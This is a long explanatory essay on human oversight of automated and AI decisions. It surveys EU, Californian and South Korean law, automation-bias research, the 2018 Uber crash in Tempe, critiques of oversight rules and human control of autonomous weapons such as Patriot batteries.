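An override only helps if the employee responsible for it has the training and permission to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also inform people when a system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as employment and credit, makes or helps make decisions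 about them.

One part of Article 26 comes closer than Article 14 to requiring a human decision. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The police may not rely solely on the system's output for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

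Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Annex III systems were originally due to comply by 2 August 2026. In its recitals, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

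The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but those intended for private users have no such deadline. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, although Article 26 still requires competent overseers.

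### Machines that drive themselves

An autonomous forklift makes thousands of steering and braking decisions in a shift, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals with this by specifying the powers a supervisor must have over the whole machine. It applies from 20 January 2027. That date comes from a correction to the printed regulation, which gave 14 January, and the Omnibus did not change it.

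The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which its essential safety functions work without permanent interaction from an operator. Where relevant, this machinery must have a supervisory function that remotely gives a supervisor a full and accurate view of its operation and movement, and warns her of dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention. She can use the function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must be unable to operate when the function is not active.

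The supervisor is on the loop, but the forklift cannot run without its supervisory function, whereas the bank's program sent out refusals while the officer was at lunch. The regulation does not require permanent supervision, so the supervisor may still not be paying attention.

The AI Act's own oversight rules will apply to these machines through the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly, so the Commission must add corresponding requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, but the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus does not say they must also reflect Article 26. The Article 26 duty to appoint a competent and properly supported overseer may therefore not apply to someone who buys an autonomous forklift.

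### California's rules on dismissal and medical care

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, witness interviews and the employee's work. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

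News reports made the duty sound a little stricter than it is. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) correctly reports that a person cannot merely approve the automated decision, but adds that they must provide their own evidence. Under the wording that National Law Review quotes, they could instead check the data the software used. This requires more than signing off on the decision, but it may not reveal an error in the data itself.

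The law covers more than generative AI. It can cover a statistical tool that scores attendance or productivity if the tool assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. But the law is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the earlier bill covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors. The new law leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer could claim that it dismissed someone mainly because of a manager's own impression and that the software's score only supported the decision.

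SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* instead gives 1 January 2027, the date a companion law on notices of layoffs caused by automation takes effect. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce SB 947, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

California has had a more demanding rule for health insurance since January 2025, when SB 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", took effect. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) reports that software may not "deny, delay or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity, and that a licensed professional must decide each patient's case individually. Despite the law's name, the professional can be a licensed health professional other than a physician, if they are competent to evaluate the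 clinical issues. Whoever decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, said in a California Senate statement that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care. The law requires a human only for decisions that would leave the patient worse off, so an insurer may still let software approve treatment. This keeps easy approvals fast and lets professionals focus on refusals. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports on a related law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

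### A right to refuse in South Korea

Under Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, people can refuse a decision made by a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. They can also ask for an explanation. If they do either, then unless the organisation has a justifiable reason not to, it must stop applying the decision or take other necessary steps, such as having a human process the case again or explaining the decision.

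The right to refuse has wide exceptions. It does not cover decisions that are based on consent or a legal requirement, or that are necessary for a contract, though the person can still ask for an explanation. The article also excludes certain automated decisions by public agencies. Many decisions about customers and employees are based on a contract, so the right may be unavailable to many of the people who would want it. The GDPR allows automated decisions on a similar contractual basis, but people keep the right to human intervention.

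South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI to arrange for human management and supervision, whether or not anyone complains. High-impact AI includes systems for recruitment and loan screening. The equivalent European duties will start almost two years later.

### One dismissal in Lyon and Sacramento

Suppose a retailer uses the same program to review timecards at its warehouses in Lyon and Sacramento. At each site, the program flags an employee for chronic absenteeism and recommends dismissal, but the employee was on protected leave. National Law Review uses this mistake to illustrate the California law. Under each law, the manager's next step is what matters.

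| What the manager does | GDPR, already in force | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | California, from 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the program send the dismissal letter | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Not expressly forbidden, but someone must be able to override the program | Unlawful |
| Clicks "confirm" without opening the file | Probably still a solely automated decision | A breach if the manager lacks the competence, training, authority or support to oversee it | Unlawful, because nobody has corroborated the output |
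| Opens the file and finds the leave | A human decision, so Article 22 does not forbid it | The manager can override the recommendation | The employer may not use the output |

The Lyon retailer might argue that automated dismissal is necessary for the employment contract. This argument seems weak, since employers dismissed people before such programs existed. If an outside supplier calculates the absenteeism score and the retailer follows it almost every time, the employee could also rely on the SCHUFA judgment in a claim against the supplier. That case concerned credit, so a court would have to decide whether its reasoning applies to employment.

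Once the AI Act's duties apply, the retailer will have to tell the Lyon workers and their representatives about the program before using it. But those duties may not apply if the supplier put the program on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act allows national laws that protect workers better, so a French court could still find the dismissal unjustified.

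The Sacramento employee would hear about the program later, in a written notice that SB 947 requires when the employer informs her of a decision that relied primarily on the software. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, name a human contact and state that the employer cannot retaliate against her for using her rights. She can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the program used. The 2025 bill would have required notice before use in most cases.

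If she had no protected leave and really had missed many shifts, the reviewer could corroborate the absences and the employer could dismiss her. SB 947 would not require the reviewer to ask whether a warning would have been fairer, so it would protect employees better against unsupported outputs than against harsh policies.

### Can these duties fit AI agents?

The timecard program produces one recommendation per employee. An AI agent might instead read the records, question supervisors by email, compare shift patterns, draft warnings and change the rota. If it took 5,000 steps in a week, checking each for thirty seconds would take a person nearly 42 hours. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a review of more than 40 regulatory documents, uses the term "human oversight paradox" for this kind of conflict, in which rules require human control of systems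 designed to act autonomously.

Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", not approval of every step, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. The retailer could set the agent's goal, restrict which records it may open, and require approval before it sends warnings or dismissal letters. Someone could then watch for unusual patterns and suspend the agent if necessary. This resembles the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. The Machinery Regulation already takes a similar approach to forklifts.

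Goals and limits work best when people can foresee what the system might do. A forklift has a defined working area and a physical safe state. An agent with access to email and personnel records may affect people in ways nobody foresaw, and stopping it does not recall emails it has already sent. Article 14 still requires an overseer to be able to override the system's output in a particular situation, which is difficult if she cannot find the relevant step among 5,000.

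This form of oversight also cannot replace a human decision where Article 22 or SB 947 requires one. A monthly review of dismissal rates might satisfy part of Article 14, but it would not give the employee in Lyon a person to hear her case or corroborate anything about the employee in Sacramento. The retailer would need both general limits on the agent and individual review before any dismissal. The reviewer might see only the agent's persuasive summary, so she would have to go back to the timecards and the personnel file. If an early step had labelled the employee unreliable and everyone relied heavily on that label, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the label itself could be the decision.

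EU legislators have barely addressed agents directly. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in the codes for the bodies that assess systems, but it leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Responsibility can also shift to the user. A retailer that turns a general-purpose agent into a tool for personnel decisions may legally become its provider, with all of a provider's design duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer would then have to make the override and the stop button work without the supplier's help.

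## Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

The law can give a loan officer the power to override her bank's program, but that does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose the program decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. The officer reviews every decision and catches 60% of the errors, so she corrects 30 and misses 20. She also overturns 4% of the 950 decisions that were right, which adds 38 new errors. The bank ends up with 58 wrong decisions, eight more than it would have had without her review.

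The officer finds most of the program's errors and leaves 96% of its correct decisions alone. But the program makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so overruling even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors.

### When an override helps

Let *e* be the share of decisions the program gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the error rate is

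*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without her, it is *e*. Review therefore helps only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning that she corrects more errors than she introduces, so more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, she overrides 68 decisions and is right about 30 of them, or 44%. If she still caught 60% of the errors, the bank would gain only if she overturned fewer than 30 of the correct decisions, or less than about 3.2%.

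This condition gets harder to meet as the program improves. The table keeps the officer's habits the same and changes only the program's accuracy.

| Program's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 6 | about 40 | about 44 |

This officer improves the results of any program that errs in more than 6.25% of cases and worsens the results of one that errs less often. If a bank bought a more accurate program and kept the same conscientious officer, her reviews could then do more harm than good.

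The formula gives every error the same weight, but some errors are often worse than others. A hospital might accept many needless follow-up scans to avoid missing one tumour. In the first example, the officer's reviews are still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are on average at least 1.27 times as serious as those she introduces. The formula also assumes that noticing an error is enough to fix it. That is true for a yes-or-no decision, but an officer who sees that the program has offered the wrong loan amount may replace it with another wrong amount.

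The officer's *c* and *f* vary with how much she trusts the program, and experiments suggest that people often trust machines when they shouldn't.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias reduces the share of errors that people catch. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers two types of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors when they follow a machine's wrong advice.

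*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October 2026, takes its clearest estimate of commission errors from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on the standard scale for suspicious findings. They were shown suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

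When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about four in five mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got only 19.8% right, compared with 24.8% for those with moderate experience and 45.5% for the most experienced. Long experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

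These percentages do not predict how often radiologists would go wrong in an ordinary clinic. Researchers have to put many machine errors into a small number of cases to have anything to measure. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and the software raised at least one false alarm in half of them. Readers who see that many errors may become suspicious of the software, and the experiment would then understate automation bias. But participants also know that no patient depends on their answers, so they may take less care than they would at work.

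The errors can also follow a pattern, which worries critics of biased algorithms. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment by Jabbour and co-authors, run between April 2022 and January 2023, in which 572 clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states each saw nine descriptions of hospital patients. Systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate. Regulators had recommended that AI models explain their outputs so that clinicians could spot such errors, but the researchers noted that little data showed that explanations work. Drawing on the wider literature, Gaube and colleagues similarly say that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees real understanding or reliable intervention.

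AI can help doctors even when it also causes some of their mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Each clinician examined 200 ligaments with and without AI assistance, in a randomised crossover design. The clinicians did better with the AI, but 45.5% of the mistakes they still made with it were due to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

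That figure is a share of mistakes, not of diagnoses, so it could rise simply because the AI had eliminated other kinds of mistake. Bauer cites it to show that the AI Act can anticipate automation bias but cannot prevent it. That seems right, but the knee study compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not. Judging an overseer requires comparing the machine and overseer working together against the machine alone.

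### Are the two together better than the machine alone?

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how likely criminal defendants were to fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Some participants saw a risk score of the kind that some American courts consult before trial, but their predictions were still worse than the score alone. Participants were also poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been. They used the score unevenly, in ways that raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones, which shows that a person can add bias to an algorithm's output. The participants were not judges, who have training and more information, so the size of the effect in a courtroom is uncertain.

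In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is what we would expect from the override formula, since a weaker judge who disagrees with a stronger one is usually wrong.

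Requiring a person and a machine together to outperform the better of the two is a demanding standard, and an organisation can have good reasons to settle for less. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes when the machine is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together outperform either alone. A hospital that keeps a radiologist on hand in case the software crashes does not need synergy, but a legislature that relies on human review to correct biased decisions needs at least error detection.

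Most of this evidence predates today's AI. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had appeared by mid-2023, and the mammography and knee studies are from the same year. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that generative models may make automation bias worse, because fluent and assured language can make an answer seem more reliable than it is, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. If newer systems also make fewer errors, overseers have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. The older percentages are therefore a weak guide to how a bank officer would handle a well-written recommendation from a 2026 model.

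### The death in Tempe

Laboratory studies rarely last long enough to show how months of supervising a mostly reliable machine affect a person's attention. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 gives some idea. Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

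| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing the record of her movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
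| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing where there was no crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and could not predict her path.

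Uber delayed braking for one second because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. Uber was in effect relying on the operator to catch the real emergencies, but it gave her no warning during the second when she most needed one.

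The operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

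The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when a system seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Research the NTSB cites found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so operators tend to be less watchful when a system is more reliable. The earlier table therefore overstates the value of human review. It assumed that the officer would catch 60% of errors however rare they became, but the officer's catch rate would probably fall along with the program's error rate.

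Uber had removed other protections. It had originally put two people in each test car, but about five months before the crash it began sending out operators alone. Cameras in the cars recorded the operator, but supervisors said they rarely watched the videos. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

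### Who absorbs the blame

In a paper first circulated in 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a common outcome of accidents like this one. The human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over how the system behaved. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

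Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency.

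Elish's idea fits Tempe only in part. The operator deserved some of the blame, because she had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time, and she chose to watch television. But Uber, not the operator, controlled the design that made her attention the last safeguard and the decision to leave her alone in the car. Uber could also have predicted that some operators would stop watching the road.

Punishing one operator does little to keep the next one alert. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and installed a camera system that detected when the driver looked away for several seconds, alerted the driver at once and reported the lapse to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and eventually stopped suppressing its own. The NTSB judged that adding the second operator and the new camera "begins to address" the failures of oversight.

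A bank or a benefits office can create a moral crumple zone without a crash, for example by making one officer sign several hundred refusals a day. The moral crumple zone is a stronger objection to human oversight than human error is, because it suggests that a badly designed oversight rule can leave the public worse off than no rule.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green develops that objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). People worry that government algorithms will be inaccurate, biased or too inflexible for high-stakes decisions, and legislators often respond by requiring human oversight. Green accepts that this might be an effective compromise between the algorithms' benefits and risks if overseers could do what the rules expect. He argues that they can't, so the rules leave the algorithms' harms in place and create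 a false sense of security about adopting them.

Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a program that often mistakes irregular earnings for fraud. The office would otherwise have to defend the program's accuracy, but an oversight rule lets it reply that a caseworker checks every accusation. People may then never debate whether the program is fit for use. If the program goes on to accuse honest people, the office can blame the caseworkers.

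Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for a given kind of decision, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, does not require a public vote or review as a condition of using a system.

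His argument is most convincing when the algorithm is unfit for its purpose, because a caseworker who corrects accusations one at a time cannot repair a program that measures the wrong thing. It is less convincing as a general claim that overseers do not help. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI tended to do well together when the people were the better judges, as is presumably the case when an agency buys a poor program. An agency also has to compare the new arrangement with the one it replaces. If caseworkers alone made 120 errors in 1,000 claims, and caseworkers using the program made 58, the new arrangement would more than halve the errors, even if the program alone would have made only 50.

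### What overseers need

Green's objection would be much weaker if agencies knew how to make oversight work. Researchers largely agree on what an overseer needs, though they have tested only some of it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that oversight is effective only if all four are met. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Tempe operator had the means to intervene, and her training gave her much of the knowledge, but Uber's arrangements did little to secure the other two conditions.

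The most obvious thing overseers need is time. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, to check student tests graded by an AI system using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for undeserved points there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is understandable but a poor way to find the worst errors.

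Selective checking makes sense if the overseer knows where errors are likely. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, say this requires that the relevant information be available and that she notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a bank's program may be unreliable for applicants who have just moved to the country. The officer overseeing it cannot act on that if her screen does not show when an applicant arrived, if the date is buried among fifty other fields, or if nobody has told her why it matters.

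Training can help with the last of these, but the mammography and knee studies suggest that expertise alone is not enough. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on using AI to shortlist job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output also affected the quality of their decisions. It found early evidence that reducing automation bias requires changes to both the technology and the organisation around it.

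An overseer also needs the authority to refuse, and an employer that lets her use it. *Beyond Automation*, a conceptual paper on medical responsibility, lists independence, knowledge, authority, time and information among the things a clinician needs to challenge a machine. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Suppose a bank expects its officer to clear 300 files a day, and a file takes one minute if she agrees with the program and twenty if she does not. She is officially free to disagree, but ten disagreements would take more than three hours of her day.

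Adding more people does not always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that with two designated overseers, each might leave the responsibility to the other. Uber's second operator was valuable partly because the two operators had separate jobs. Faas and colleagues found that overseers wanted to understand their own role clearly, contribute something meaningful and exchange views with coworkers. These wishes matter for safety as well as comfort because, as Gaube and colleagues note, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

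Designers could also hide some AI outputs from the overseer. Wang and colleagues identified a range of outputs that were especially likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that hiding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study from January 2026, withholding doubtful predictions improved the joint results of human and AI when the human was the better judge, but showing every prediction worked better when the AI was. Neither result comes from a trial in which clinicians worked with such a filter.

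*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that they generally recommended remedies without assessing how well the remedies worked. It does cite one experiment on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The evidence therefore partly answers Green. There are good reasons to believe that time, authority and better design would help overseers, but an agency that provides them cannot yet assume that its oversight works.

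### How an agency could find out

To meet Green's standard, an agency would have to measure the three quantities in the override formula. It could take old cases whose correct outcomes it now knows, run them through the program, and mix them into its caseworkers' ordinary files. The caseworkers would need to work at their usual pace, without knowing which files were tests. The agency could then count how many of the program's errors they corrected and how many of its correct decisions they overturned.

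In the example at the start of this section, the officer corrected 30 errors and introduced 38. A difference of eight among 68 overrides could easily be due to chance. If the same rates held, the bank would need more than 4,000 cases before the difference passed the usual statistical test. It would also have to repeat the measurement after every major update to the program, and periodically between updates, since overseers can become complacent.

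For some decisions, no one ever learns the right answer. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have done so, so it cannot tell from its records how many of the program's refusals its loan officer was wrong to confirm. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom both the program and the officer wanted to refuse.

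## Who decides when a weapon uses force?

A commander cannot undo a strike on the wrong target the way a bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan, and she may have had only seconds to prevent it. Armed forces have been automating parts of an attack for decades, so the argument now is mostly about which parts must stay with a person.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly five steps. Someone sets the mission, including its purpose, area and kinds of target. Then a person or a machine finds possible targets, selects one and engages it (uses force against it). Until the strike lands, someone may be able to call it off.

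| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Supervised air-defence battery | Munition that hunts radars by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission | A commander | A commander, who also sets the rules for firing | A commander |
| Finding targets | The pilot, often with help from software | Software | Software |
| Selecting a target | The pilot | Software | Software |
| Engaging it | The pilot | Software, unless the crew stops it | Software |
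| Calling off the attack | The pilot | The crew, if there is time | Nobody, unless the munition has a recall link |

The pilot is in the loop, the battery's crew is on the loop, and the commander who launches the munition is over the loop. US policy counts both the battery and the munition as autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and this includes weapons that an operator can override.

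Selecting a target can be hard to distinguish from setting a mission. Under the directive, an operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of tanks has selected the targets herself, so the missile is only semi-autonomous, even if it controls when it fires and steers itself. If she sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, the missile selects the targets. She may then not know what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. This can happen even if the weapon doesn't use AI.

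### Does a supervisor with seconds to decide have the final say?

The crew of a Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, can either approve each launch or let the software fire unless someone intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The transponder that should have identified the jet as friendly was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they reflected missiles from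 around the world, not just those Iraq might have. It also found that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot battery killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that interference had created a false track resembling a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

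The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the software they were supposed to check. They also had strong reason to trust it, because hesitating could have killed them if the target had been a missile. Automation bias may have played a part, but even a sceptical operator would have needed some independent evidence that the track was a jet. An extra minute might have provided that evidence, but only because the jet would have turned.

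In the second case, the officer had the authority to withhold fire but did not realise that his order would cause a launch. The most important decisions came earlier, when people wrote the classification criteria and chose the firing mode. Better control over those decisions could have saved both aircraft without slowing the battery's response to real missiles.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, with some 60 Patriot units deployed. This created millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very small error rate could be deadly.

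### Three standards for human control

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association criticised this omission when the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The Pentagon had a diplomatic reason to keep the phrase. It has been central to the US position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. American diplomats have argued there that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

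Under the directive, the Pentagon in effect licenses its own autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most new ones before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops use them. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator for further input.

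Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by other machines. Patriot does this kind of job, so the exemption covers a type of weapon whose supervisors have already failed to prevent deadly mistakes. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and understandable controls. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

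The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. Since 2021 it has said that states should limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale of use, and allow them only where there are no civilians. It would also require effective supervision by a person who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

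Meaningful human control, which some philosophers define by tracking and tracing, is the least settled of the three standards. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and any autonomous weapon that targets people. It lists the two bans separately, perhaps because a weapon could respond to its commander's reasons and still select people to kill.

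| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC proposal | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot selects and fires at each target | Allowed without senior review | Not covered, because it is not autonomous | Allowed if the pilot has enough information to judge |
| Supervised battery defending a base against missiles | Allowed without senior review | Allowed within limits on area, time and targets | Depends on whether the crew can recognise a false alarm |
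| Munition that hunts radars alone for six hours | Allowed if senior officials approve it twice | Perhaps allowed, if its effects are predictable and someone can switch it off | Depends on how well the commander can foresee what it will hit |
| Drone that selects and kills soldiers by itself | Allowed if senior officials approve it twice | Banned | Disputed |

The ICRC's proposal is the clearest about the drone, which it would ban even if the drone mistook civilians for soldiers less often than human pilots did. That will seem wrong to anyone who judges weapons by how many innocent people they kill. The directive leaves room for the argument that a weapon that kills fewer civilians should be allowed, but the protection it provides depends on what the reviewing officials consider appropriate.

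### Has the Pentagon changed its rules?

The directive dates from 2012, and its last known revision took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December 2026, no updated text seems to be public.

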